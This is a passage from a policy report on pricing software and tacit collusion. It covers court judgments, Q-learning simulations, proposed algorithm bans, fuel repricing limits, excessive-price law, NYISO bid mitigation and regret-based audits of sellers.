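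### Would software that reads only public rents be legal?

A landlord with a single building of 100 apartments might use a vendor's pricing software. Each night, the software reads rivals' advertised rents and vacancies from listing websites, combines them with the landlord's own records and recommends a rent by morning. It never uses rivals' private data.

The RealPage judgment allows the use of public data. These include asking rents, discounts and availability that anyone can find on a website, in a brochure or at the building, and whatever a landlord tells a person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. A figure the landlord gives to a caller who asks about renting a two-bedroom apartment is therefore public. If RealPage gets the same figure by asking the landlord directly, it counts as private unless the general public can also readily find it.

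The landlords' own settlements are stricter in places. The *Final Judgment* (2026) for Greystar, entered in March by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, bars the company from using software trained on other owners' private data, however old, unless the software complies with the RealPage judgment. Greystar also may not agree with another landlord, even tacitly, to use a particular product. Willow Bridge's proposed settlement rules out third-party software with rent floors based on competing buildings' rents, whether or not those rents are private.

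In Congress, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would extend the approach beyond housing. LegisTrack's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025) summarises the bill as a ban on pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, with a legal presumption that some algorithmic pricing is price fixing. The bill would also introduce audits and require large firms to disclose their use of such software. It was still in committee at the start of 2026.

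| Measure | What triggers it | The landlord's public-data software |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 of the Sherman Act | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | Allowed, unless landlords agreed to use it |
| RealPage judgment | Rivals' private data at runtime, recent private data in training, or features that favour increases | Allowed |
| Greystar judgment | Software that uses other owners' private data, rent floors that the vendor sets, or an agreement with another landlord on which product to use | Allowed without such a floor or agreement |
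| Willow Bridge settlement (proposed) | Software that uses other owners' private data, or floors based on competitors' rents | Allowed without such a floor |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | An algorithm that relies on competitors' private data | Allowed by the ban |

New York's S.7882, California's AB 325 and San Francisco's ban also deal with shared pricing software, though a federal ruling has blocked part of New York's law. The reach of such laws depends on whether liability is triggered by using private data, using any data about rivals, or using the same vendor as rivals. If the trigger were private data, the 100-apartment landlord would be safe. If it were any data about rivals, the landlord would have to switch off the nightly search, even though a manager could still read the same rents off a sign down the street. If it were a shared vendor, the landlord's liability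 would depend on whether its neighbours had bought the same software, which it may not know.

A private-data trigger is the easiest of these to obey, but it protects tenants least when rivals' advertised prices are enough to soften competition. In the earlier two-seller market, copying a public price raised prices to about 0.61. Brown (2025) argues in *Data and Price Competition* that rivals' prices are a special input for this reason and may deserve scrutiny even where other data do not. What counts as "private" is also open to dispute. Under Willow Bridge's proposed settlement, information is not private merely because a third party sells it by subscription, which leaves room for argument about whether data from a service whose only subscribers are landlords are private.

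Bans on personalised prices address a different harm, which Hepner (2026) described to a Senate committee as firms using personal data to detect a buyer's "need, or even desperation".

Of the three triggers, only the one that covers all rival data would reach landlords who share no vendor. If their separate programs learned not to undercut one another, as in the earlier hotel example, a regulator would find no pooled data to remove and no shared vendor to monitor. To stop this without banning software that reads public prices, the regulator would have to restrict how the programs learn.

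## The case for restricting algorithms that learn to price

The evidence that separate programs can learn not to undercut one another comes mostly from simulated markets. Simulations had produced high prices before 2020, but economists found the results hard to interpret. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak ran learning programs that chose how much to produce, and output settled below the competitive level. It was lower still when the programs had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory cannot collude by rewarding or punishing what a rival did, so the programs had more likely learned badly.

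Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tried to distinguish collusion from poor learning. They built a market whose competitive price they knew, let pairs of programs learn to price by trial and error, and examined the resulting pricing rules as well as the prices. The programs had no instructions to collude, no way to exchange messages and no prior knowledge of the market.

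### How the programs learn

The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each situation the program might face and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate, the Q-value, of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. Later profits count for less, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a profit one round away counts for 95% of the same profit now.

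In most rounds, the program charges the price with the highest Q-value in the current row. It then observes its profit and corrects that one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation the program faced, a is the price it charged, π is the profit it made and s′ is the situation it faced next. The learning rate α determines how far a single result moves the estimate. In the main experiment α was 0.15, so each new estimate was 85% old estimate and 15% new information.

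The two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. They set prices simultaneously, choosing from 15 prices evenly spaced between about 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was about 1.92. Each program remembered only the two prices from the last round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and its table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

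Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them about 0.323 a round. If this went on forever, staying at 1.78 would be worth 0.323 / (1 − 0.95), or 6.46. Suppose one program's estimate for cutting to 1.62 is higher, at 6.52, so it cuts. It earns 0.355 that round, but its rival then lowers its own price, and the highest Q-value in the new situation is 6.19. The new estimate for cutting is 0.85 × 6.52 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.19), or 6.48. If prices recover and this happens again, the estimate drops to 6.44, below the 6.46 for staying at 1.78. From then on, the program charges 1.78 unless it is experimenting, even though its formula has no term for rivals or collusion.

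The program has to experiment because it never corrects a cell that it doesn't visit. At first it picks every price at random, and after t rounds it picks at random with probability e^(−βt). In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so it still picked at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

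### What the programs learned

The economists measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (fully collusive profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% when the sellers compete and 100% when they collude perfectly. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate α and the exploration parameter β, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the main experiment it was 85%. Each seller made a profit of about 0.32 a round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under full collusion.

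| Change to the main experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Future profits count for little (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row shows a control test that the earlier simulations failed. When future profits hardly count, the threat of a price war should not deter price cuts, so programs that learn properly should compete. They nearly did, since the coarse list of prices alone could account for a gain of about 12%. Programs without memory also came close to competing.

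Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In the most common case, where both had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, and the program that had made the cut charged slightly more than that. The price war was mild, with prices staying well above 1.47. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

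Learning took about 850,000 rounds for middling values of α and β, which is more than a year and a half of trading at one round a minute. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, though the training would carry over only partly. When the economists paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Both sellers used the same kind of program, and economists still dispute whether other learning methods give similar results.

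### Banning programs by how they respond

Harrington knew of an earlier version of this experiment when he wrote about the two booksellers. In that version, the programs could choose only a low price or a high price, and they started out competing. They kept competing 18% of the time and used a collusive pricing rule more than half the time. On average, they took 165,000 rounds to learn to collude, or about 115 days at one round a minute.

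Harrington concluded that the law could stop relying on evidence of communication, because an investigator can examine a program's pricing rule. He proposed a per se ban on pricing algorithms with defined properties that support supracompetitive prices. In the simple market with two prices, the ban would cover any program whose price depends on what its rival charged before. A seller could charge either price but could not use it to reward or punish a rival. Harrington offered this definition only for that market and did not recommend it for real ones.

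He described two ways to check a program. An investigator can read the code, which works for Q-learning because the pricing rule picks the price with the highest Q-value in each row, but does not work well for programs built on large neural networks, whose rules are too complex to read. The investigator can also run the program on chosen inputs, for example by changing only the rivals' prices while holding costs and demand fixed.

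Calvano's results suggest that such a test would have to try several rival prices. In their market, a seller that wanted only the best price for the next round, and expected its rival's price to stay the same, would respond to a rival's 1.62 with about 1.54. The colluding programs charged the same price in their price war, so an investigator who tried only 1.62 could not tell collusion from competition. Trying 1.43 and 1.74 would reveal the difference, because the competitive responses are about 1.46 and 1.59, while the colluding programs charged about 1.54 in both cases and then raised their prices again.

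The test is harder with a program that is still learning, because the version an investigator runs may not be the one that set last year's suspicious prices. The experiment with new partners also suggests that a program that colludes with its usual rival may not collude with a stand-in, so an investigator would need to supply the prices the program faced in its market.

Harrington also considered how many programs a ban should cover. He suggested judging a definition of the banned class by the chance that it catches a collusive program, divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. In a hypothetical example, a ban on all programs that use rivals' prices might catch 95% of collusive programs and 60% of competitive ones, a ratio of about 1.6. A ban on programs that start price wars might catch 70% and 5%, a ratio of 14. A regulator should not simply pick the highest ratio, because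 a very narrow ban that caught 10% and 0.5% would have a ratio of 20 but would leave 90% of collusive programs legal.

He was fairly hopeful that a good definition exists. Pricing software helps a firm estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, adjust quickly and tailor prices to customers. None of these requires a firm to influence what its rivals will charge. Some hinder collusion, because random price experiments disrupt coordination and rivals find it hard to monitor personalised prices.

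Harrington looked for a legal basis in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. The commission's guidelines at the time called for something like the rule of reason, and Harrington accepted that some programs might need that treatment instead of an outright ban.

#### The proposal in Science

In 2020 Harrington joined the four economists in a *Science* article that turned this idea into a research programme. Calvano and colleagues proposed first producing collusion in simulated markets, where the experimenter knows the competitive price. They would then look for properties that the collusive pricing rules share, and finally constrain the learning programs to test whether this prevents collusion.

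The article names three properties to look for: temporary price wars, price matching, and a stronger reaction to a rival's price cut than to a rival's price rise. It was unclear whether programs could learn price matching, and the third property would not be expected from competing firms. Learning programs might also find collusive rules that no economist has imagined. An auditor with a fixed list would miss these, so the article suggests building programs that can explain their own pricing.

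The article offers two legal routes. Section 5 could make certain algorithms unlawful, and a 2017 US case against the trader Michael Coscia over programmed trading rules is a precedent. Firms could also be held legally responsible for whatever pricing rules their programs learn, which would encourage them to check for collusion themselves. The article's evidence from real markets was a study of German petrol stations, where switching to pricing algorithms was associated with a 20–30% rise in the markup over cost. The researchers could not see when stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from other data.

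### Higher prices without collusion

A test for price wars would miss some of the harm that MacKay and Weinstein (2022) describe in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. They argue that software can raise prices even when every seller does what is best for itself. This can happen when one firm can reprice more often than another, or when a firm commits to a fixed rule by handing its pricing to a program.

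A difference in speed can raise prices without either seller punishing the other. Suppose that in the earlier market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, seller 2 can change its price only once a week, while seller 1's software picks its best response every day. Seller 2 knows that if it charges less, seller 1 will too, so it has less reason to cut its price. Its best weekly price rises from about 0.55 to 0.57, and seller 1's price rises by only about 0.005, to just over 0.50. Both sellers earn slightly more and buyers pay slightly more.

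Commitment can do much more damage. For example, Seller 2's copying software brought both prices to about 0.61. The harm in a real market would depend on how closely buyers compare the products and what the software commits the firm to do.

MacKay and Weinstein note that sellers in algorithmic markets may charge quite different prices, which can look like healthy competition. They found a pack of allergy tablets at $17, $14 and $13 on three large retail sites, and a shopper who chose the cheapest might still have paid more than the competitive price. A single firm can set off these higher prices by buying better software. Since antitrust law does not reach this conduct, they favour regulating prices directly, and consider limiting how often firms may reprice and banning them from basing prices on their rivals' prices.

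In the example, a rule that put both sellers on the same weekly schedule would remove seller 1's advantage, and prices would return to 0.50 and 0.55, but it would not stop a program that matched prices once a week. A ban on relying on rivals' prices would stop the matching, but it would also stop a seller's software from lowering its price to meet a competitor's.

Limits on repricing would do little to stop two programs that had already learned to collude. At ordinary interest rates, a profit tomorrow is worth almost as much as a profit today, so a price war that starts a day later would still deter undercutting. But the limits could make learning much slower. At one price change a day, 850,000 rounds of learning would take more than 2,300 years. A firm could get around this by training its program in a simulation or by using a faster learning method.

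### Limits on repricing at petrol stations

The main experience with limits on how often prices can change comes from petrol stations. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to announce each day's price the afternoon before and keep it for 24 hours. This did not prevent coordination. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in 2019 that petrol companies in Perth, the state capital, took about three years to settle into a shared pattern of price rises. The biggest companies experimented and led until the others followed, and margins rose. The companies could see every rival's price and were able to coordinate with only one price change a day.

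Austria has limited petrol price rises since 2009, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). Stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. In 2012, Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Heimeshoff compared the Austrian scheme with Western Australia's and found that prices fell only under the Austrian one.

Germany adopted the Austrian model in 2026. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026) allows fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, and took effect on 1 April. The Bundestag acted after war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices. According to a Bundestag paper, some pump prices had risen by much more than crude oil, and the federal cartel office had criticised how often stations repriced. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) reports that stations had been changing prices more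 than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of a sharp rise followed by a gradual fall.

ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and found that retail margins on petrol rose by around six cents a litre. Smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins by more than the big chains did. The effect on diesel was unclear because international prices were so volatile. Two weeks is a short time to judge a rule that drivers and stations were still getting used to, but later reports did not show lower prices either. In June the government's first evaluation found that prices changed only six or seven times a day and were steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* (2026).

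The rule's design may be part of the reason. A station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon cannot undo the cut until the following noon, so cutting is riskier than before. Stations also have a reason to start high at noon and come down later, and they can all raise their prices at the same moment. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reported that the motoring association ADAC found the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices for E10 petrol had reached a record 14.6 cents a litre.

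A limit on repricing should at least be easy to check, since German stations must report their prices almost in real time. Even so, Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* cited data showing about 17,000 price rises outside the permitted time in the first six weeks. In September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, considered abolishing the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

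The German experience provides little evidence about the speed advantage that worries MacKay and Weinstein. The German rule limits price increases but not cuts, so a station with fast software can still undercut a slower rival all day. The Western Australian rule, which fixes prices in both directions, is closer to the kind of rule their argument supports.

### Which programs would a ban cover?

A ban on certain algorithms has to define them, and the usual definitions are very broad. MacKay and Weinstein quote the legal scholar Michal Gal, who in 2019 defined algorithms as "structured decision-making processes that automate computational procedures" to reach decisions from data, a definition that would include a corner shop's spreadsheet. Chen notes that the word covers everything from simple automatic rules to complex AI, and that millions of businesses use something in that range.

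Simple rules are easier to inspect because they usually give the same output for the same input and an auditor can read their source code. Chen adds that they can still become very complicated once a firm combines enough of them. A legal line between "simple" and "learning" programs would therefore not reliably separate programs an auditor can understand from those an auditor cannot. It would also permit the matching rule that takes prices to 0.61.

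Defining the class by what programs do avoids this problem, but the same feature can lower costs in one market and support high prices in another. Gal lists speed and analytical sophistication as the main advantages of algorithms, and Harrington counts quick adjustment among the benefits unrelated to collusion. Yet the *Science* article observes that a cartel member gains less from cheating when rivals respond quickly. A ban therefore cannot always remove the harm and keep the benefit.

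The table applies four possible rules to programs from the earlier examples. The daily repricer is seller 1's software, which picks its best response to seller 2's weekly price.

| What the rule bans | "Match the lowest rival" | Calvano's trained programs | Daily repricer | Demand forecaster that ignores rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning prices by trial and error | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned if it experiments with prices |
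| Using rivals' prices | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Answering price cuts with a temporary price war | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Repricing more than once a week | Allowed, but slower | Allowed, but slower | Allowed, without its advantage | Allowed, but slower |

The ban on price wars does the least damage to ordinary software and has the best support from Calvano's experiments, which identified the price war directly. Adding price matching to the banned properties, as the *Science* article suggests, would catch the program that takes prices to 0.61. It would also catch a shop that automates a promise to match any lower price its customers find.

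Chen's alternative, regulating how pricing systems are built, would also have regulators ask whether a program commits a firm to a fixed strategy. That test covers the matching rule and the daily repricer, because both are harmful through the commitment they create. But almost any automatic pricing rule commits a firm to something, including a rule to cut prices whenever stock piles up. Regulators would still have to look at prices to find out which commitments raise them.

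## The case for acting on high prices themselves

Other scholars would have the law act on high prices themselves. A buyer who pays 0.60 instead of 0.50 loses the same amount whether two managers agreed on the price or two programs learned to charge it, so these scholars see little reason for the law to treat the cases differently. Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, has developed this position in the most detail, although he had human managers in mind.

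### Kaplow's proposal

In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, Kaplow (2013) compares the usual ban on price fixing, which depends on how rivals communicated, with what he calls a direct approach. Under this approach, sellers are liable if there is strong enough evidence that they coordinated to raise prices, however they did it.

The choice matters only in disputed cases. Kaplow (2015) points out in *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing* that everyone agrees competitive pricing is legal and a conspiracy caught on tape is not, but people disagree when there is strong evidence of coordinated prices and no direct evidence of secret meetings. Most lawyers would then ask whether a court can infer that the firms had the forbidden kind of conversation, which Kaplow thinks is the wrong question. Two petrol stations on opposite corners can raise prices together by changing the numbers on their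 signs, and hardly anyone calls that an agreement, although everyone would if the owners exchanged the same messages in a bar.

A court using the direct approach would look for sudden price drops that resemble price wars, firms' own estimates of costs and demand, and documents showing how the firms expected rivals to react. The email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise "colusive" would have counted for more under this approach, because the plaintiffs would not have had to show how the phone companies reached an understanding. If software set the prices, its pricing rule would also be evidence.

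Kaplow's sharpest criticism of the usual ban is that it leads courts to read some evidence backwards. When prices look coordinated in a market with four sellers, a court may infer that the sellers talked, because they would find it hard to coordinate otherwise, and hold them liable. When prices look coordinated in a market with two sellers, the court lets them go, because they could easily have coordinated by watching each other. But coordination is more likely to be real with two sellers, and probably lasts longer and raises prices further. Kaplow calls this a paradox of proof, and admits that it weakens under some assumptions about when firms need to talk. Calvano's learning programs fit the claim that two sellers coordinate more easily, since they colluded less successfully with four sellers than with two.

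#### Penalties instead of orders

Turner and Breyer objected that no court could sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals. Kaplow replies that a court does not need to give that order if it can impose penalties large enough to deter, because what is rational for a firm depends on what it expects to pay. The argument that the law cannot require irrational behaviour would equally protect profitable fraud and pollution. Others object that a monopolist may legally charge a high price, so two sellers should be allowed to as well. Kaplow answers that competition law is everywhere stricter with groups than with single firms, and that accepting this argument would also make ordinary cartels legal.

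In the two-seller market, prices of 0.60 and 0.66 earn the sellers an extra 0.018 per arriving buyer and overcharge those who still buy by about 0.063. If the sellers had to repay the overcharge, collusion would be unprofitable once they expected to lose in court more than about 29% of the time. Private plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can collect triple damages, which would lower that threshold to about 10%.

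The same penalties could also fall on honest sellers. If costs were 0.26 and 0.38, the competitive prices would be 0.60 and 0.66, and the two sellers would together earn about 0.19 per arriving buyer. A court that mistook them for colluders and awarded triple damages would take almost all of that. Sellers who feared this might charge less than they need to, or leave the market. Kaplow treats such errors as the central problem in designing a rule. He would address them by setting the burden of proof high enough, and he argues that for any given number of convictions, the direct approach would convict fewer innocent firms than the usual ban. He also concedes that economists know too little about how much coordination occurs, and how reliably it can be detected, to be confident about the best rule.

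Harrington's two booksellers did not know that their programs were colluding, so a penalty could deter them only by making them test a program before using it. Kaplow's rule covers only coordination, so it would not apply to a seller whose faster software raises prices slightly without any threat of a price war.

### Laws that need no agreement

Courts have not adopted the direct approach, but several existing laws let an authority act without proving an agreement.

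| Power | What the authority must show | What it can order | Used on pricing software by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation | Some feature of the market restricts competition | Changes in conduct, price caps, sale of businesses | No known case |
| Germany, section 32f | A significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition that other powers probably cannot fix | Changes in conduct, separation of business units, sale of assets as a last resort | No, but one suspended case concerns fuel price reports |
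| EU, Article 102 | A dominant position and an unfairly high price | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, an order to stop | No known excessive-price case |
| US, Section 5 of the FTC Act | An unfair method of competition | An order to stop, but no fine for a first violation | Yes, in a claim against Amazon |

#### Market investigations in the United Kingdom

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a market and act on harmful features of its structure or of the way sellers or customers behave, even if nobody has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, concluded that Britain's three largest cement producers were coordinating. It required one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a plant. It also delayed the publication of industry sales data and banned the letters in which producers announced general price rises.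 These two measures resemble the limits on information in the RealPage judgment, but the Commission imposed them after studying the market, without having to prove a conspiracy. After an investigation that ended in 2016, the CMA also regulated prices directly by capping what households with prepayment energy meters pay.

#### Germany's section 32f

Germany gave its federal cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in 2023. The office must first publish an inquiry into the sector. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen und anderer Gesetze* (2023), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, lists "uniform or coordinated conduct" among the possible malfunctions, so parallel pricing may be enough. The problem must have persisted or recurred over three years and be unlikely to disappear within two more, so the office would have to wait years to use this power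 against two learning programs that started colluding tomorrow. Among other measures, it can stop firms from publishing information that encourages parallel behaviour.

In March 2026 the Bundestag made the power easier to use (Jeromin 2026, *Fuel Markets in Crisis*). The office can now find that a market is malfunctioning and order remedies in a single decision, and it no longer has to show that a firm contributed significantly to the malfunction. Jeromin thinks this suits concentrated markets, where the harm often does not come from any one firm's conduct. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) object in *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* that only the legislature should have such broad powers. Before the 2023 reform, the legal scholar Schweitzer told the Bundestag that the reform broke with the principle that remedies require a violation.

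The office has opened one case, on wholesale fuel, in March 2025. According to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the case focused on Argus Media and S&P Global, whose detailed price reports could make collusion easier. The office wanted to know which traders supplied the figures. In April 2026 a Düsseldorf court ruled that the two services did not have to answer while their appeals were pending. It doubted that the office could demand such information in a section 32f case, and gave more weight to the protection of press sources. It also doubted that the services should have to remedy problems in a market in which they do not trade. The Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel* (2026). If the doubt about firms that do not trade is upheld,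 a vendor of pricing software could make the same argument, though its programs affect the final price much more directly than a market report does.

#### Excessive prices

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, including by charging unfair prices. In the 1978 *United Brands* case on banana prices, the Court of Justice asked whether the gap between price and cost was excessive and, if so, whether the price was unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The European Commission applied Article 102 to the drug company Aspen, whose prices for six cancer medicines exceeded costs by almost 300% on average. In 2021, Aspen agreed to cut those prices by about 73%.

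Most sellers with pricing software are not dominant. EU law recognises that several firms can be dominant together if they can watch and punish one another, which describes tacit collusion well, but the Commission has not used this to challenge such a group's high prices. In 2020 it proposed a New Competition Tool that would have covered markets where algorithms make tacit collusion more likely, as *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) describes, but it later dropped the proposal.

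Germany went further for fuel in April 2026. Its new section 29a prohibits refineries and fuel wholesalers with market power from charging prices that "unreasonably" exceed their costs. The section also covers firms that are not dominant but whose customers have no realistic alternative. The firm has to prove its costs and justify them if they are well above what is normal in the market. Rengier and Preetz, who advised an oil company on the bill, note in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026) that German authorities and courts had almost always judged prices by comparison with other markets because they found comparisons with cost too difficult.

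The reversed burden deals with part of that difficulty, but Jeromin worries that it could turn competition enforcement into price regulation, because it is unclear what happens when a firm cannot document its costs. The office's president, Andreas Mundt, said in n-tv's *Bundeskartellamt* (2026) that it had opened proceedings against all refineries by June 2026. In August a court confirmed that two of them had to supply data, according to n-tv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026). Mundt has insisted that his agency is "a competition authority, not a pricing authority".

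#### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Harrington saw Section 5 as a possible basis for banning algorithms, but an earlier attempt to use it against tacit collusion failed. In 1983 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) condemned practices that four makers of lead additives for petrol had adopted independently, such as announcing price rises well in advance. A federal appeals court set the order aside the next year, ruling that the FTC needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

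The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon includes a claim that may fit this test better. The FTC alleges that a program called Project Nessie predicted which products other online shops would raise prices on if Amazon did, raised Amazon's prices on those products and kept them high once the others followed. It says Amazon gained more than $1 billion this way. Amazon says the program was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the program years ago. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2024. The claim does not depend on an agreement between Amazon and its rivals, but it targets what the program did, and a high price alone would not have been enough.

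Authorities can also act before prices rise. Gal and the economist Dan Rubinfeld propose using merger review, which is already based on likely outcomes, to block mergers that would make it easier for algorithms to coordinate. This would not help in markets that are already concentrated.

### Electricity bids in New York

These cases take years, but an outcome rule in New York's wholesale electricity market works within hours. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the state's grid and the market in which power plants sell to utilities. Each plant offers electricity at a price per megawatt-hour (MWh). NYISO accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough power, and the most expensive one it accepts roughly sets the price that every plant at that location receives. A plant the grid cannot do without can therefore raise everyone's price with one very high offer.

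NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, part of its tariff, sets out two tests. The figures below were in force in mid-2025.

The conduct test compares a bid with the plant's reference level, an estimate of what the plant would bid under competition. NYISO prefers to use the lower of the mean and median of the plant's accepted bids from competitive periods over the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. If NYISO lacks the data, it uses either market prices at the plant's location during the lowest-priced half of the hours the plant ran, or a figure based on operating costs that it works out with the owner. A bid fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. Energy bids below $25 always pass.

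A bid fails the impact test if it raised the market price by at least 200% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. If a bid fails both tests, NYISO can replace it with a default bid based on the reference.

Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW. Cheap plants offer 700 MW at $30 or less. Plant A has 200 MW and a reference of $40, and plant B offers 200 MW at $60. If A bids $40, NYISO buys all of A's power and half of B's, and the price is $60. If A bids $190 and nobody else has power to sell, NYISO buys all of B's power and half of A's, and the price is $190.

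A's bid fails the conduct test because it exceeds the $140 limit, and it fails the impact test because it raised the price by $130. NYISO therefore treats A's bid as $40, and the price returns to $60. A is not fined and still receives $60 for each MWh, so it loses only the extra profit. Without the rule, buyers would pay $130,000 an hour more, and A would earn $15,000 an hour above its reference level instead of $4,000.

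If a fourth supplier offered 100 MW at $110, A's high bid would raise the price by only $50. NYISO would leave the bid alone, and A would sell nothing.

The limits are loose because they are meant to catch extreme bids. A bid of $139 passes the conduct test even though it would raise the price by $79. The rule is much stricter where full transmission lines keep out cheaper power from elsewhere. In those areas, the allowed increase in real time is the lower of the ordinary limit and

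0.02 × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours

Here the average price covers the past 12 months, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the constrained hours are those in which the lines were full. With an average price of $50 and 1,000 constrained hours, A could bid only $8.76 above its reference. Even if it did so in every constrained hour, the year's average price would rise by at most about 2%.

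#### What makes this possible

NYISO can ignore whether A acted alone, colluded or used a learning program because it has information that a competition authority usually lacks. Fuel is most of the running cost of a gas plant, and gas trades at published prices. An owner with unusual costs can report them, and NYISO treats its reports as biased if they overstate fuel prices by too much over 90 days. NYISO also has every bid before it sets the price, so it can rerun its market software with A's bid lowered to see what the price would have been. Potomac Economics' *New York ISO* describes how an outside firm monitors the whole arrangement and reports directly to NYISO's board.

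Most retailers sell products that differ from their rivals' and have costs that are harder to assign to a single sale. In the two-seller market, seller 1's competitive price of 0.50 is 400% above its cost of 0.10, so a 300% limit on the markup over cost would prohibit that price. A limit based on past prices would not help if the sellers had already been colluding for 90 days, because the reference price would then be 0.60. Even refineries claim to have trouble producing cost data. In Autohaus' *Daten der Raffinerien*, the head of the German fuel industry's association said that gathering the data the cartel office wanted was a huge problem because firms did not have most of it. The industry has an interest in saying so, but the claim would be more believable from a small shop.

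Online marketplaces come closest to having an operator like NYISO, because the platform sees every seller's price and decides which offers customers see first. Assad and colleagues describe simulations in which a platform weakened collusion between algorithms by giving more exposure to sellers that cut prices. Gal suggests that governments encourage platforms to do this. However, the Bundeskartellamt ruled against Amazon in the first half of 2026 for hiding merchants' offers when it considered their prices too high, and ordered it to give up €59 million. Unlike NYISO, which owns no power plants, Amazon competes with the merchants whose prices it caps, and the office feared that the caps could force some of them to sell below cost.

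## The case for auditing sellers from their pricing data

An authority looking at an online shop has neither NYISO's cost data nor its ability to rerun the market, but it may be able to tell whether the shop passed up profit. A colluding seller charges more than its most profitable price given its rivals' current prices, so its records should show that a lower price would have earned it more.

Hartline and colleagues built an audit on this idea in 2024. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) relaxed its demands on sellers in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, and Hartline set out the theory behind it in his 2026 survey. He argues that a rule on pricing software should let sellers optimise and use what they know, and that any seller should be able to comply without heavy computing, whatever its rivals do. He also argues that the regulator should work from pricing data without reading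 source code.

### Two ways to measure regret

Suppose a seller charged the price pₜ in round t, and let uₜ(q) be the profit that a price q would have earned in that round, with the buyer and the rivals' prices unchanged. Over T rounds, the two measures are:

best-in-hindsight regret = maximum over q of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)]

swap regret = maximum over f of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(f(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret compares it with what the seller would have earned under the best rule for replacing the prices it used. For example, a rule might replace 0.66 with 0.52 and leave every other price unchanged. A rule can also replace every price with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large as best-in-hindsight regret.

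In a two-seller example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1, whose cost is 0.10, can recognise the quarter of buyers who value each product at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. A low-value buyer accepts 0.30 with probability 0.4, and seller 1 makes 0.20 on each of these sales, so its profit from this group is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.020 per arriving buyer. At 0.66, seller 1 sells to 28.2% of all arrivals and makes 0.56 on each sale, which adds 0.158.

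| Seller 1's prices | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 (what it charged) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
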